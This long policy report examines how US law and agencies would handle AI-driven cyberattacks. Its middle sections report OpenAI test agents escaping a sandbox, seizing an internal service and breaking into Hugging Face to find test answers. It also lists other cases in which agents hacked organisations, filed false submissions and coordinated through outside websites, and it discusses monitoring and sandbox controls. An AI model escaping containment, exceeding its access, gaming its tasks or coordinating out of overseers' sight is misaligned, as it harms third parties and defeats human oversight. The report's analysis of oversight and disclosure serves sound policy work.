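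Outside an emergency, regulators may face challenges to their authority. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, a federal appeals court suspended the instruction in July, and the agency withdrew it in October.

### Declaring a significant incident

The Secretary of Homeland Security can also release money for the response. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary may declare a "significant incident", which the law defines almost exactly as PPD-41 defines a significant cyber incident. The Secretary must consult the National Cyber Director and conclude two things:

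- a specific significant incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently;
- the government's other resources are probably not enough to deal with it.

The Secretary must make this decision personally. A declaration lasts up to 120 days and can be renewed. The Secretary must notify Congress immediately and publish the declaration in the Federal Register within 72 hours, without naming any affected company.

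The declaration gives CISA access to the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which received $100 million in the infrastructure law of November 2021. CISA can use the fund to search for intruders, analyse malicious software, and give grants for new equipment or technicians. The money can go to states and private companies as well as federal agencies. The declaration does not give CISA power to issue orders, since Congress described the purpose as voluntary help for non-federal organisations (PolicyRisk's *§677 Sense of Congress* (2026)).

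No Secretary appears ever to have declared an incident. The law requires a notice in the Federal Register, and none is known. Spending records also suggest that there has been no declaration. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025), part of a public collection of federal budget documents, lists the fund's 2022 instalment as $19.95 million and shows all of it unspent on October 1, 2025. OpenOMB's records for the 2023 and 2024 instalments show the same figures. A Secretary could have declared an incident and spent nothing, but keeping the declaration secret would have broken the law.

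The attacks of autumn 2026 look like a reasonable case for using the power. CISA had confirmed numerous incidents and was short of staff, so the Secretary could plausibly have found its ordinary resources insufficient. The doubt over whether attacks by different groups using the same tool are "related" applies here too, because the law uses the same word as PPD-41.

The Secretary can sign standby contracts with incident response firms without a declaration, and can pay for them from the fund. This authority may be the most useful part of the law in an AI-driven crisis. Response firms were already reporting many more breaches than the year before, and a town water system that calls one during a large attack may have to wait behind the banks. A contract signed in advance could reserve some of the firm's people for victims that can't afford to compete. The three unspent instalments total $59.85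 million, or about $120,000 for each of 500 victims.

The Secretary's powers under this law expire on November 15, 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *§677g Sunset* (2026).

### Private companies against foreign criminals

These powers all deal with victims' machines or with devices that attackers have hijacked. In August 2026 President Trump approved a programme for private companies to target the attackers' own systems abroad. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) covers surveillance operations, in which a company secretly enters a criminal group's systems to collect information, and effects operations, in which it disrupts or destroys those systems.

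A company can't simply hack back. Federal law makes that a crime, with an exception for authorised law enforcement and intelligence activity, so the memorandum places companies under government control. A company that joins goes through several steps:

1. It passes vetting and signs a contract with the Justice Department or Homeland Security.
2. It proposes an operation, perhaps using information from a bank or a state agency that criminals have attacked.
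3. Officials check that the operation won't interfere with the work of other departments or the intelligence agencies.
4. The programme's two directors, one from each department, review the plan and approve it in writing.
5. The company carries it out under federal supervision. If it finds that it has hit an American person or computer by mistake, it must stop and report this immediately.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

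The memorandum allows the two departments to demand a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract, but it doesn't require them to, as Steptoe suggests. The risk of losing $1 million might deter a small company but wouldn't worry a large one much, and the sum could be trivial compared with the damage from an operation that went wrong.

#### Hitting a state-linked group by mistake

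The programme is for use against criminals, not governments. Officials must assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor "wholly operated" under a government's direction, unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A gang that works for a spy service half the time could therefore be a permitted target, even if officials know about the arrangement.

Steptoe points out that Russia is routinely accused of using criminals for attacks because their links to its intelligence services are hard to prove. If an American company destroyed such a group's servers, the government behind the group might retaliate against that company or against others not involved in the operation. Attackers also route their traffic through machines they have hijacked from innocent businesses, so an operation against the attackers could destroy an innocent foreign company's systems.

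ARTEX makes these mistakes more likely, because both criminals and state hackers use it. Until Microsoft tied the ConnectWise attacks to Chinese state hackers, officials with no clear intelligence about the attackers would have had to presume they were ordinary criminals. The check with the intelligence agencies should catch some of these mistakes, if officials don't cut it short because an attack is under way.

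#### AI agents on the American side

Companies may want to use AI agents for these operations. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not rule this out, and warns that an agent could go beyond its target and provoke a foreign government. It proposes testing agents on simulated networks first, including a way to shut them down, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and choosing targets more narrowly than the memorandum does.

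These are sensible minimum conditions. Written approval of every operation does little to limit an agent that can choose a new target halfway through, so the approval should list the systems the agent may access, and technical controls should block it from all others.

No operation under the programme appears to have become public yet. In the nearest precedents, companies went to court themselves. Steptoe recounts that in 2020 a Virginia court let a technology company disrupt TrickBot, a service that rented hijacked computers to criminals. In January 2026 Google took down a network that hackers used to disguise their traffic, also with a court's approval.

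The two departments had until mid-October to write the programme's procedures. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* judged that the memorandum lacked details that would decide whether it succeeded. Even with good procedures, the programme probably would not stop a three-hour intrusion. It could be more useful in the following weeks, against servers abroad that are still running the agents.

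### Cutting off the model

If the agents run on a commercial model, its developer can stop them faster than any of these measures. It can close the attacker's account, block a type of request for everyone, or suspend the whole model. Closing the account does the least damage to other people. Suspending the model would also cut off its legitimate users, who may include the utilities' security staff.

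No federal cyber incident law lets officials order an AI developer to do any of this. CISA's directives bind federal agencies, CIRCIA requires incident reports, and a significant incident declaration releases funding. TSA can give orders to a pipeline company, but not to the developer of a model that is attacking the pipeline company.

Making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency, would not help much either. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes this proposal, which would give the industry access to federal services and tools. But water is already a critical infrastructure sector, and CISA still can't order a water company to disconnect a server.

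Officials could also seek a court order. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal judges issue orders that help carry out their other orders, and the government has used it to make companies assist with warrants. In February 2016 the FBI obtained an order under the act requiring Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case in March after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided how much help a judge can demand. A judge might well order an AI developer to close one account that a criminal was using, but an order to suspend a model with millions of users would be much harder to defend. The president might also turn to general economic emergency statutes, but Congress didn't write them for cyber incidents.

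In practice, officials will ask developers to act voluntarily. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign without being ordered to, and most developers would have strong reasons to do the same, since they would not want to be known for leaving the agents running. Asking is also faster than getting a court order. But a developer can refuse or decide that the evidence is too weak, and officials should make clear that they are making a request. Even then, a developer with large federal contracts may find it hard to refuse.

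None of this works on an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies that attackers have already downloaded. Officials then have to target the computers running those copies.

| What is running the attack | Who can stop it | Whether US officials can compel them |
|---|---|---|
| One account on a commercial model | The AI developer | Not under any cyber incident law; a court order is possible |
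| A whole commercial model | The AI developer | Not under any cyber incident law; a court order is much less likely |
| An open-weight model on a server in the United States | The hosting company or the FBI | The FBI can seize the server with a warrant |
| An open-weight model on a server abroad | The hosting company, foreign police, or US agencies and vetted companies | Usually not; officials can ask the host or its government, or approve an operation against a criminal group |

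Seizing a server stops only the agents running on it. The attackers can copy the model to another server, possibly in less time than the FBI needed to get the warrant, so the utilities would still have to close the routes the agents used to get in.

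## When an AI developer is the source or the target

An AI developer can usually help the victims of an AI-driven attack by closing the attacker's account. In July 2026 OpenAI couldn't do that for Hugging Face, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents and the company didn't yet know it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people store and share AI models, data and code. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research model it never planned to release. The tests ran in a "sandbox", a computer environment meant to keep the models off the open internet. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

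The agents escaped the sandbox, guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI described these events in a technical report on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags agents probing OpenAI's research network; staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shuts the service down |
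| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its test agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins shutting the tests down |
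| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the models or data that the public downloads.

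Hugging Face was the first to detect the break-in, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The company had first tried commercial models for this work, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Other response teams should have such a model ready, or arrange special access with a developer, before they need it.

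When OpenAI (2026) announced its role, it said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been told. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's July 19 alert concerned its own network and came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

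Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by July 16, and a letter from state attorneys general (2026) identifies the agency as the FBI. It is less clear what OpenAI told the government, or when. On July 23 a White House official said Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). That day The National (2026) couldn't establish whether OpenAI had notified the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity.

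### What OpenAI gave as the causes

OpenAI's August report attributes the misbehaviour to a combination of causes. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents that worked longer on a task were more likely to join in the misbehaviour. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for reaching answers in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, so they had learned to look for them. The message board then spread the misbehaviour to agents working on separate tasks.

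People also missed chances to intervene. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how significant this was in early July. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate after learning what to look for, so the monitoring might do less well against new behaviour.

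Outsiders have checked part of this account. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on July 7 to 13, which leaves out most of the missed warnings. It states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. In September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

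### Other escapes, and how long developers took to disclose them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Some incidents took place on other organisations' equipment. OpenAI reported incidents during outside evaluations, including one run by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

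*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the Australian and Google cases below. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the two Anthropic cases, and *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes the wiki case.

| Developer | What its agents did | Delay |
|---|---|---|
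| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Found out a week after the break-in ended; told the public the next day |
| OpenAI | Breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | Told the government a month after finding out, by email to a general public inbox |
| OpenAI | Wrote to outside websites, including a dormant German wiki where researchers found about 17,000 posts | Acknowledged it on September 5, a day after the researchers published |
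| Google | Hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Told the public after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| Anthropic | Filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August | Told the public in October |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July | Noticed in late September; told the police in early October |

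Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten further websites to communicate without authorisation, in ways that didn't amount to hacking. The State Department said its systems were never compromised and it hadn't processed any of the applications. DiMolfetta's *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (2026) reported that, later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its models may also have targeted government websites.

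A legal reporting deadline would have made a large difference in Australia, where OpenAI knew about the breach for a month. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A deadline would have done little in Philadelphia, where most of the delay came before Anthropic had noticed anything, or in the Hugging Face case, where almost all of it came before OpenAI made the connection. Developers therefore need to watch their test agents closely, or a duty to report will often start too late.

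### The Hugging Face case under the federal instruments

The break-in was a cyber incident under PPD-41, even though nobody ordered it, but it is doubtful that it was a *significant* one. Although OpenAI called it "unprecedented", the directive's test for significance is harm, and the known harm was mostly to one company's private code, data and passwords. The incident would probably have been significant if the agents had planted malicious code in a model that thousands of organisations download. Officials couldn't have ruled that out on the first day, so they had reason to prepare for a significant incident while Hugging Face checked.

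The "threat actor" is harder to identify. Agents run by OpenAI carried out the intrusion, but the company's report describes their actions as unintended. It would be sensible for the FBI to focus on stopping the agents and to question OpenAI. Hugging Face didn't know OpenAI was involved when it called law enforcement. On July 16 it still thought the attacker might be using either an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards broken. During its investigation, Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server, which helped the two companies make the connection on July 20. An investigator who recognised that name earlier could have phoned OpenAI and saved several days.

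CIRCIA, the incident reporting law, wouldn't have required anyone to report in July, because CISA's rule hadn't taken effect. Under the rule's 2024 draft, Hugging Face would have had to report if it counted as a covered entity, which is uncertain. It detected the break-in during the week of July 13 and announced it publicly that Thursday, about as early as a mandatory report would have come. A covered entity that kept private files on Hugging Face might also have had to report if the agents reached those files through Hugging Face's systems.

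OpenAI wouldn't have had to report the harm to Hugging Face, since that duty falls on the victim. But the agents had also attacked OpenAI. If the company was a covered entity and its internal service had suffered a substantial loss, its discovery on July 5 would have started the 72-hour clock, and the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had good arguments against reporting, because the service supported research, customers noticed nothing, and the agents were part of a test OpenAI was running. So the draft rule probably wouldn't have produced the only report that could have come before the Hugging Face intrusion.

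CISA couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests or hand over its records. OpenAI itself decided to begin shutting the tests down on July 20, and it stopped all work with the research model on July 25. CISA could have ordered federal agencies to replace any passwords they kept on Hugging Face. Ordering them to stop using OpenAI's products would have achieved nothing, since the research model wasn't in any of those products.

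The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. Fifteen state attorneys general also wrote to the company, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 24, according to Otto (2026). A Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed an AI "kill switch" bill, which Representative Ted Lieu's office says would also have the Commerce Department accredit auditors and appoint an official to oversee AI security.

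CISA's AI playbook fits the case poorly because it defines an incident narrowly. Nelson (2026), a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in the presentation *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that an AI system meets this definition when it is the victim or target. Nobody had attacked OpenAI's agents. The playbook's checklist would still have been useful. By July 21 OpenAI could have told CISA which models were involved, which addresses and stolen passwords they had used, and what it had shut down. It could also have listed the other services where agents had used people's accounts, because those services needed to know before the public did. OpenAI published that information on July 28, when it reported four accounts on four services.

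### Whether developers must report harm by their own agents

No federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken into someone else's systems, as Fischer and Presta point out. The White House negotiated a private framework with AI companies over the summer, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that it contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release. The White House showed companies the final text at a meeting in August and wouldn't let them photograph it.

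The administration's position became firmer in October. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for developers to alert the government. But an announcement by a White House task force can't create a legal duty, and a developer that kept quiet would break no statute. Working through the Pentagon also gives companies another agency to deal with when they may already be dealing with CISA and the FBI.

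State laws come closer to requiring developers to report a model's escape. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But all three laws define these incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta write that no escape so far has clearly qualified.

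According to Fortune (2026), the European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the office, which found the disclosure insufficient. OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in, because it caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. Even so, European regulators have a legal basis for asking questions, which CISA lacks.

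Hoefer notes that a candid report would also help anyone suing the company. Congress could keep developers' reports out of court, as it did for victims' reports under CIRCIA, without excusing the developers for the break-in itself.

In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) want developers to notify both the government and the affected organisations, and to preserve evidence. Notifying the affected organisations is more urgent than notifying the government. The supplier whose tracking page the retailer's agent entered needs to find out which password the agent guessed without waiting for CISA to read a report.

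A reporting duty also needs a limit, because officials couldn't use thousands of reports about agents that tried a blocked website. Congress could require developers to notify officials within 24 hours of reasonably believing that their agent had entered someone else's system without permission. That would cover Hugging Face, the Australian portal and Google's three companies. It would leave out the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip, since the public can normally use a form or a tip line. A false submission to a government body can still waste officials' time or put someone under suspicion, so the law should also require developers to tell the body that received it.

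### When someone attacks the developer

The answers change if the developer is the victim. Suppose foreign spies copy an advanced model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from a developer's servers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, so the developer could not disable the stolen copy by closing customer accounts.

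Suppose attackers alter a model that forty water utilities use to spot failing pumps, so that it reports damaged pumps as healthy. The model still runs, and nobody is locked out. Cilluffo and Sellers note that many electric utilities already use AI tools to detect equipment problems early, and that attackers could manipulate AI agents authorized to change equipment settings.

| Question | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Spies copy a model's weights | Attackers alter a model that utilities use |
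|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a cyber incident under PPD-41? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it likely to be significant? | Doubtful | Yes, for one of the most capable models | Yes, if the utilities depend on it to run equipment |
| Whom does the FBI pursue? | Possibly nobody; it questions OpenAI | The spies | The attackers |
| Who would report under the CIRCIA draft? | Hugging Face, if covered | The developer, if covered | The developer, if covered, and any covered utility that suffers substantial harm |
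| Can CISA give the developer orders? | No | No | No |
| Does the AI playbook's definition fit? | Poorly | Yes | Yes |

PPD-41 works better in both cases than it did for Hugging Face. A person committed a crime, so the FBI has someone to pursue, and the developer can join the response without being under suspicion. The theft of a leading model would probably be significant even if no customer noticed anything, because a foreign government could use the model in its own attacks.

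CIRCIA reporting is straightforward for the theft but uncertain for the altered model. The developer would have to report the alteration once it discovered it, if it judged the loss of integrity to be substantial. A utility using the model might have nothing to report until a pump failed. The draft rule's test for attacks through a supplier might not apply, because an altered model could give a utility bad advice without letting the attackers into its network. CISA would then depend on the developer to name its customers, and should ask for that list in its first call.

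CISA could order federal civilian agencies to disconnect the altered model, but it could not order the utilities to do so. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer could restore an earlier version for everyone at once. If each utility ran its own copy, forty small technical teams would each have to restore theirs, and some might not know that the pump software contained an AI model. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has urged chief executives to find out which agents run on their systems and in their supply chains, and what those agents may access (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). A utility also needs a way to check its pumps without the model.

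The playbook was written for attacks of this sort, so the developer could follow its checklist. But SecurityWeek reports that an earlier CISA exercise counted an event as an incident only if it disrupted the AI system's behaviour and required intervention. Stealing a copy of the weights doesn't disrupt the system's behaviour, so a plan that used that definition would miss one of the most serious attacks a developer could suffer.

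### The October 2026 guidance on test environments

In mid-October CISA, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre for AI standards published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity advice on sandboxes.

Officials can use the term "super intelligence control incident" for what happened at OpenAI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. If an attacker is directing the agent, for example with a hidden instruction, the event isn't primarily a control incident. The Hugging Face break-in was both a control incident at OpenAI and an ordinary cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. The visa applications appear to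 be only a control incident.

The guidance advises developers to:

- build stronger technical limits into test environments, and watch them with separate monitoring tools;
- search for places where agents could leave messages for one another;
- avoid relying only on other AI systems to restrain the models they are testing;
- let independent auditors assess the controls;
- decide in advance when to shut a test down, and involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart one.

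After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the cause and strengthen the controls before resuming. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and sets up channels for reporting control incidents and near-misses to the agencies.

If OpenAI had followed this advice in the summer, it would probably have treated the June 27 alert as at least a near-miss. It would also have struggled to justify the restart on July 7, two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service. By then OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but it hadn't worked out why the agents were looking for them. A voluntary report to CISA that week could have prompted someone outside the company to ask why.

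Two of the recommendations differ from common practice. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. Human reviewers can still examine the most serious alerts and decide whether to stop a test, which is where OpenAI's response failed in June. On auditing, critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a few small research organisations such as METR instead of established incident response firms. A good team for a case like Hugging Face would include both, combining the research organisations' knowledge of how models behave with the firms' knowledge of how to trace an intruder.

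The guidance is voluntary, so the companies that most need it can ignore it. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed to four layers of controls and audits in a White House accord in September, but Cairncross has described the administration's executive order on AI as an attempt to avoid regulation, according to CyberScoop (2026).

NIST is also working on longer-term standards. The AI Action Plan directed it to help include AI in the standards and plans organisations use to respond to incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined the problem in May, and Nelson's presentation covered possible changes to NIST's general guide to incident response. A national standard for developers' safety reports, which the White House task force discussed in November, would let CISA compare a report from Google with one from Anthropic, but wouldn't require either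 company to send one.

### Whether AI should be a critical infrastructure sector

On August 20, 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. Johnson reports that the sector would include the main models and their weights, the companies that build them, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

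Presidents have set the list of sectors by directive, so President Trump could add AI without Congress. Designation would then change several things:

- AI would have its own sector agency, with a legal duty to assess the sector's risks, share information with its companies and support them in an incident.
- That agency would normally join a Cyber Unified Coordination Group when an attack affected AI companies, which would settle the question of who represents them.
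- AI companies would have a stronger claim on free federal services, such as incident response and threat intelligence. The main gain is priority when CISA can't help everyone.

It might also bring more AI companies under CIRCIA, but the Act defines the sectors by reference to a 2013 presidential directive, and lawyers could dispute whether a sector added later counts.

Designation alone wouldn't let CISA order a developer to stop a test, suspend a model or fix a flaw. It also wouldn't require developers to test models for safety before release or to report harm that their agents caused to others.

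In their proposal, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that AI already meets the description of critical infrastructure. Many public and private services depend on a few models, so one attack could spread across several sectors. Maksimov favours CISA because it has experience with problems that cross industries. The threat is also physical, since Iranian drones have attacked Amazon data centres. PPD-41 covers cyber incidents and wouldn't apply to a drone strike, whereas a sector agency could plan for both.

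Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects the government to eventually treat at least the most advanced models as critical infrastructure, but thinks existing sectors such as information technology might be able to cover them. Other industries, including space and cloud computing, have asked for the same status. Hayden also predicts a fight over which agency would lead, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken a larger role in AI under this administration. CISA's staff shortage is another argument against a new sector, which would compete with water utilities for the agency's technicians even though AI developers can afford to hire their own.

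A sector agency for AI would also face a conflict of interest more often than most sector agencies. It would be the developers' partner, and after a case like Hugging Face it would be helping a company whose agents had just attacked someone else. Officials who work with that company every week might be slow to press it for records. If CISA became the sector agency, it should assign different people to the developer and to the victim.

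Designation is useful in the cases of the stolen weights and the altered pump model, because the developer needs help and the government needs to know whom to call. A named AI team within CISA's existing information technology work could largely meet both needs sooner, because departments would not first have to agree on who leads.

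## Rehearsing the response and timing it

Victims, AI developers and several agencies have to pass work to one another quickly during an AI-driven attack, and exercises can show whether they're able to. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident. In a functional exercise, they carry out the steps from their usual workplaces without touching live systems. The federal government runs both kinds, but it doesn't appear to have published results from any exercise in which civilian agencies worked through an AI-driven attack from first report to repairs.

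### The two AI tabletop exercises

On June 13, 2024, CISA held the first federal exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to work through an incident involving an AI system. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Defense Department, OpenAI, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, CyberScoop reported. Officials from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

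The discussion covered how to understand an AI incident, what information to share, and how companies and officials could work together. FedScoop reported that Clayton Romans of the JCDC, CISA's forum for working with companies, wanted newer and more experienced AI companies to leave with a common vocabulary.

The second exercise, in September 2024, simulated an AI incident in financial services. It took place at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models. Participants, including infrastructure companies that were adding AI to their operations, tried out a draft of the AI playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

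Both exercises focused on incidents involving AI systems, which may explain the playbook's narrow definition. Romans also warned that hackers could use AI to speed up their attacks and run more of them, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). A four-hour discussion can't show how long it takes to find the right person at a water company outside business hours.

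In a *Thoughts* blog post about the first exercise, Lucas praised CISA for running it but called "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve as a whole. Lucas suggested asking what specific information each party lacks. In the eleven-utilities case, the developer doesn't know whether the two break-ins were real, and the utilities don't know what commands the agents ran. An exercise could measure how long each side takes to get its answer from the other.

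### Cyber Storm

CISA holds a national cyber exercise, Cyber Storm, every two years. The most recent with published results took place over three days in April 2024. More than 2,200 people took part, from 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states, 11 other countries and more than 100 companies. In the scenario, a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes used badly configured cloud services to attack food and agriculture companies, among others.

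The after-action report, CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), found that players who reported an incident heard nothing back, and that officials spent too long deciding how sensitive information was, even when it was already public. It also found that sector agencies, with a few exceptions such as the Defense Department, lacked the knowledge and resources to help coordinate a technical response.

CISA and other agencies rated the incident "high", but some relevant agencies lacked the resources to contribute. The White House's Cyber Response Group thought "severe" was more realistic because of the incident's size. Either rating would make an incident significant under PPD-41, so the disagreement didn't affect whether officials could form a coordination group.

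The Cyber Response Group recommended forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, but the exercise ran out of time before the players could see one at work. They never tested the part of PPD-41 meant for the worst attacks. CISA also left out the CIRCIA reporting rules because it wanted to test only rules already in force. The attackers in the scenario were people using malicious software, with no AI agents. The exercise took place before the staff cuts at CISA, so the agency might do worse today.

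CISA planned the next exercise, Cyber Storm X, for autumn 2026, with 2,000 participants. Its announcement, which HSToday republished as *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, lists AI risks among the new threats but doesn't describe the scenario. CISA doesn't appear to have published results yet. The report on the previous exercise took about five months, so officials may not have the lessons from Cyber Storm X until spring 2027.

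### Exercises with an AI attacker

The Army has rehearsed its response to an AI-driven attack. On April 27, 2026, it invited 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise. In the scenario, set during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond.

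According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the Army wanted to find existing AI tools that would help its defenders, and planned to try out promising ones within 30 to 90 days. Participants in the exercise also looked at policies that slow the Army's adoption of AI. The scenario was about the Army's own networks, which it can order its own people to fix, so it couldn't test a response in which the victim, such as a town water system, has to be asked to act.

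Other recent exercises cover more of the civilian side. The National Guard's 2026 Cyber Shield exercise centred on an attack on electrical power, with one team imitating real attackers. At another exercise, Cyber Fortress, CISA ran a tabletop for state and federal agencies, according to the Virginia National Guard. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* that the organisers of a simulated conflict over Taiwan concluded that Washington must prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services without starting a war. Civilian agencies would handle much of the response to such attacks.

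### An invented campaign against 60 organisations

None of these exercises shows how the legal deadlines would compare with the speed of a fast attack, but a simple calculation can. The campaign below is invented, as are all its numbers except the legal deadlines and the three-hour pace that Microsoft reported for some of the autumn's intrusions.

In this scenario, AI agents break into 60 organisations in three days. The 25 infrastructure companies among them are all covered entities under the draft CIRCIA rule, and every break-in is serious enough to report. None of the companies is a pipeline operator or other transport business that the Transportation Security Administration already requires to report to CISA.

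| Victims | Number | Must report to CISA today | Must report once CIRCIA applies | CISA can order to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Defense or intelligence bodies | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Federal court | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State and local governments | 14 | 0 | Those the rule covers | 0 |
| Critical infrastructure companies | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Others, such as a hospital billing company | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
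| Total | 60 | 8 | At least 33 | 8 |

Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, only eight of the 60 victims must report to the agency today. CIRCIA would raise that number to at least 33, or to 42 if nine of the 14 state and local governments had 50,000 or more residents, the draft rule's threshold. But CISA could still give orders to only eight victims.

### The attack and the deadlines on one clock

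At three hours per intrusion, one team of agents could break into 24 organisations in 72 hours. Reaching 60 in that time would require a new intrusion every 72 minutes on average, which three teams working at the same time could achieve with a little time to spare.

The timeline needs some further assumptions:

- On Monday at 9 a.m., a software maker publishes an update for a remote-access program. The agents study it and start exploiting the flaw at once.
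- CISA rates the flaw as one of the most urgent that morning, so federal civilian agencies have three days to install the update.
- Each victim notices the break-in 24 hours after it begins.
- Only the federal civilian agencies report, and each takes the full hour it is allowed. The agents enter the first at 3 p.m. on Monday and the others at intervals of about nine hours.
- CISA recognises a campaign when it receives a third matching report, and needs six more hours to issue an emergency directive and a public warning.

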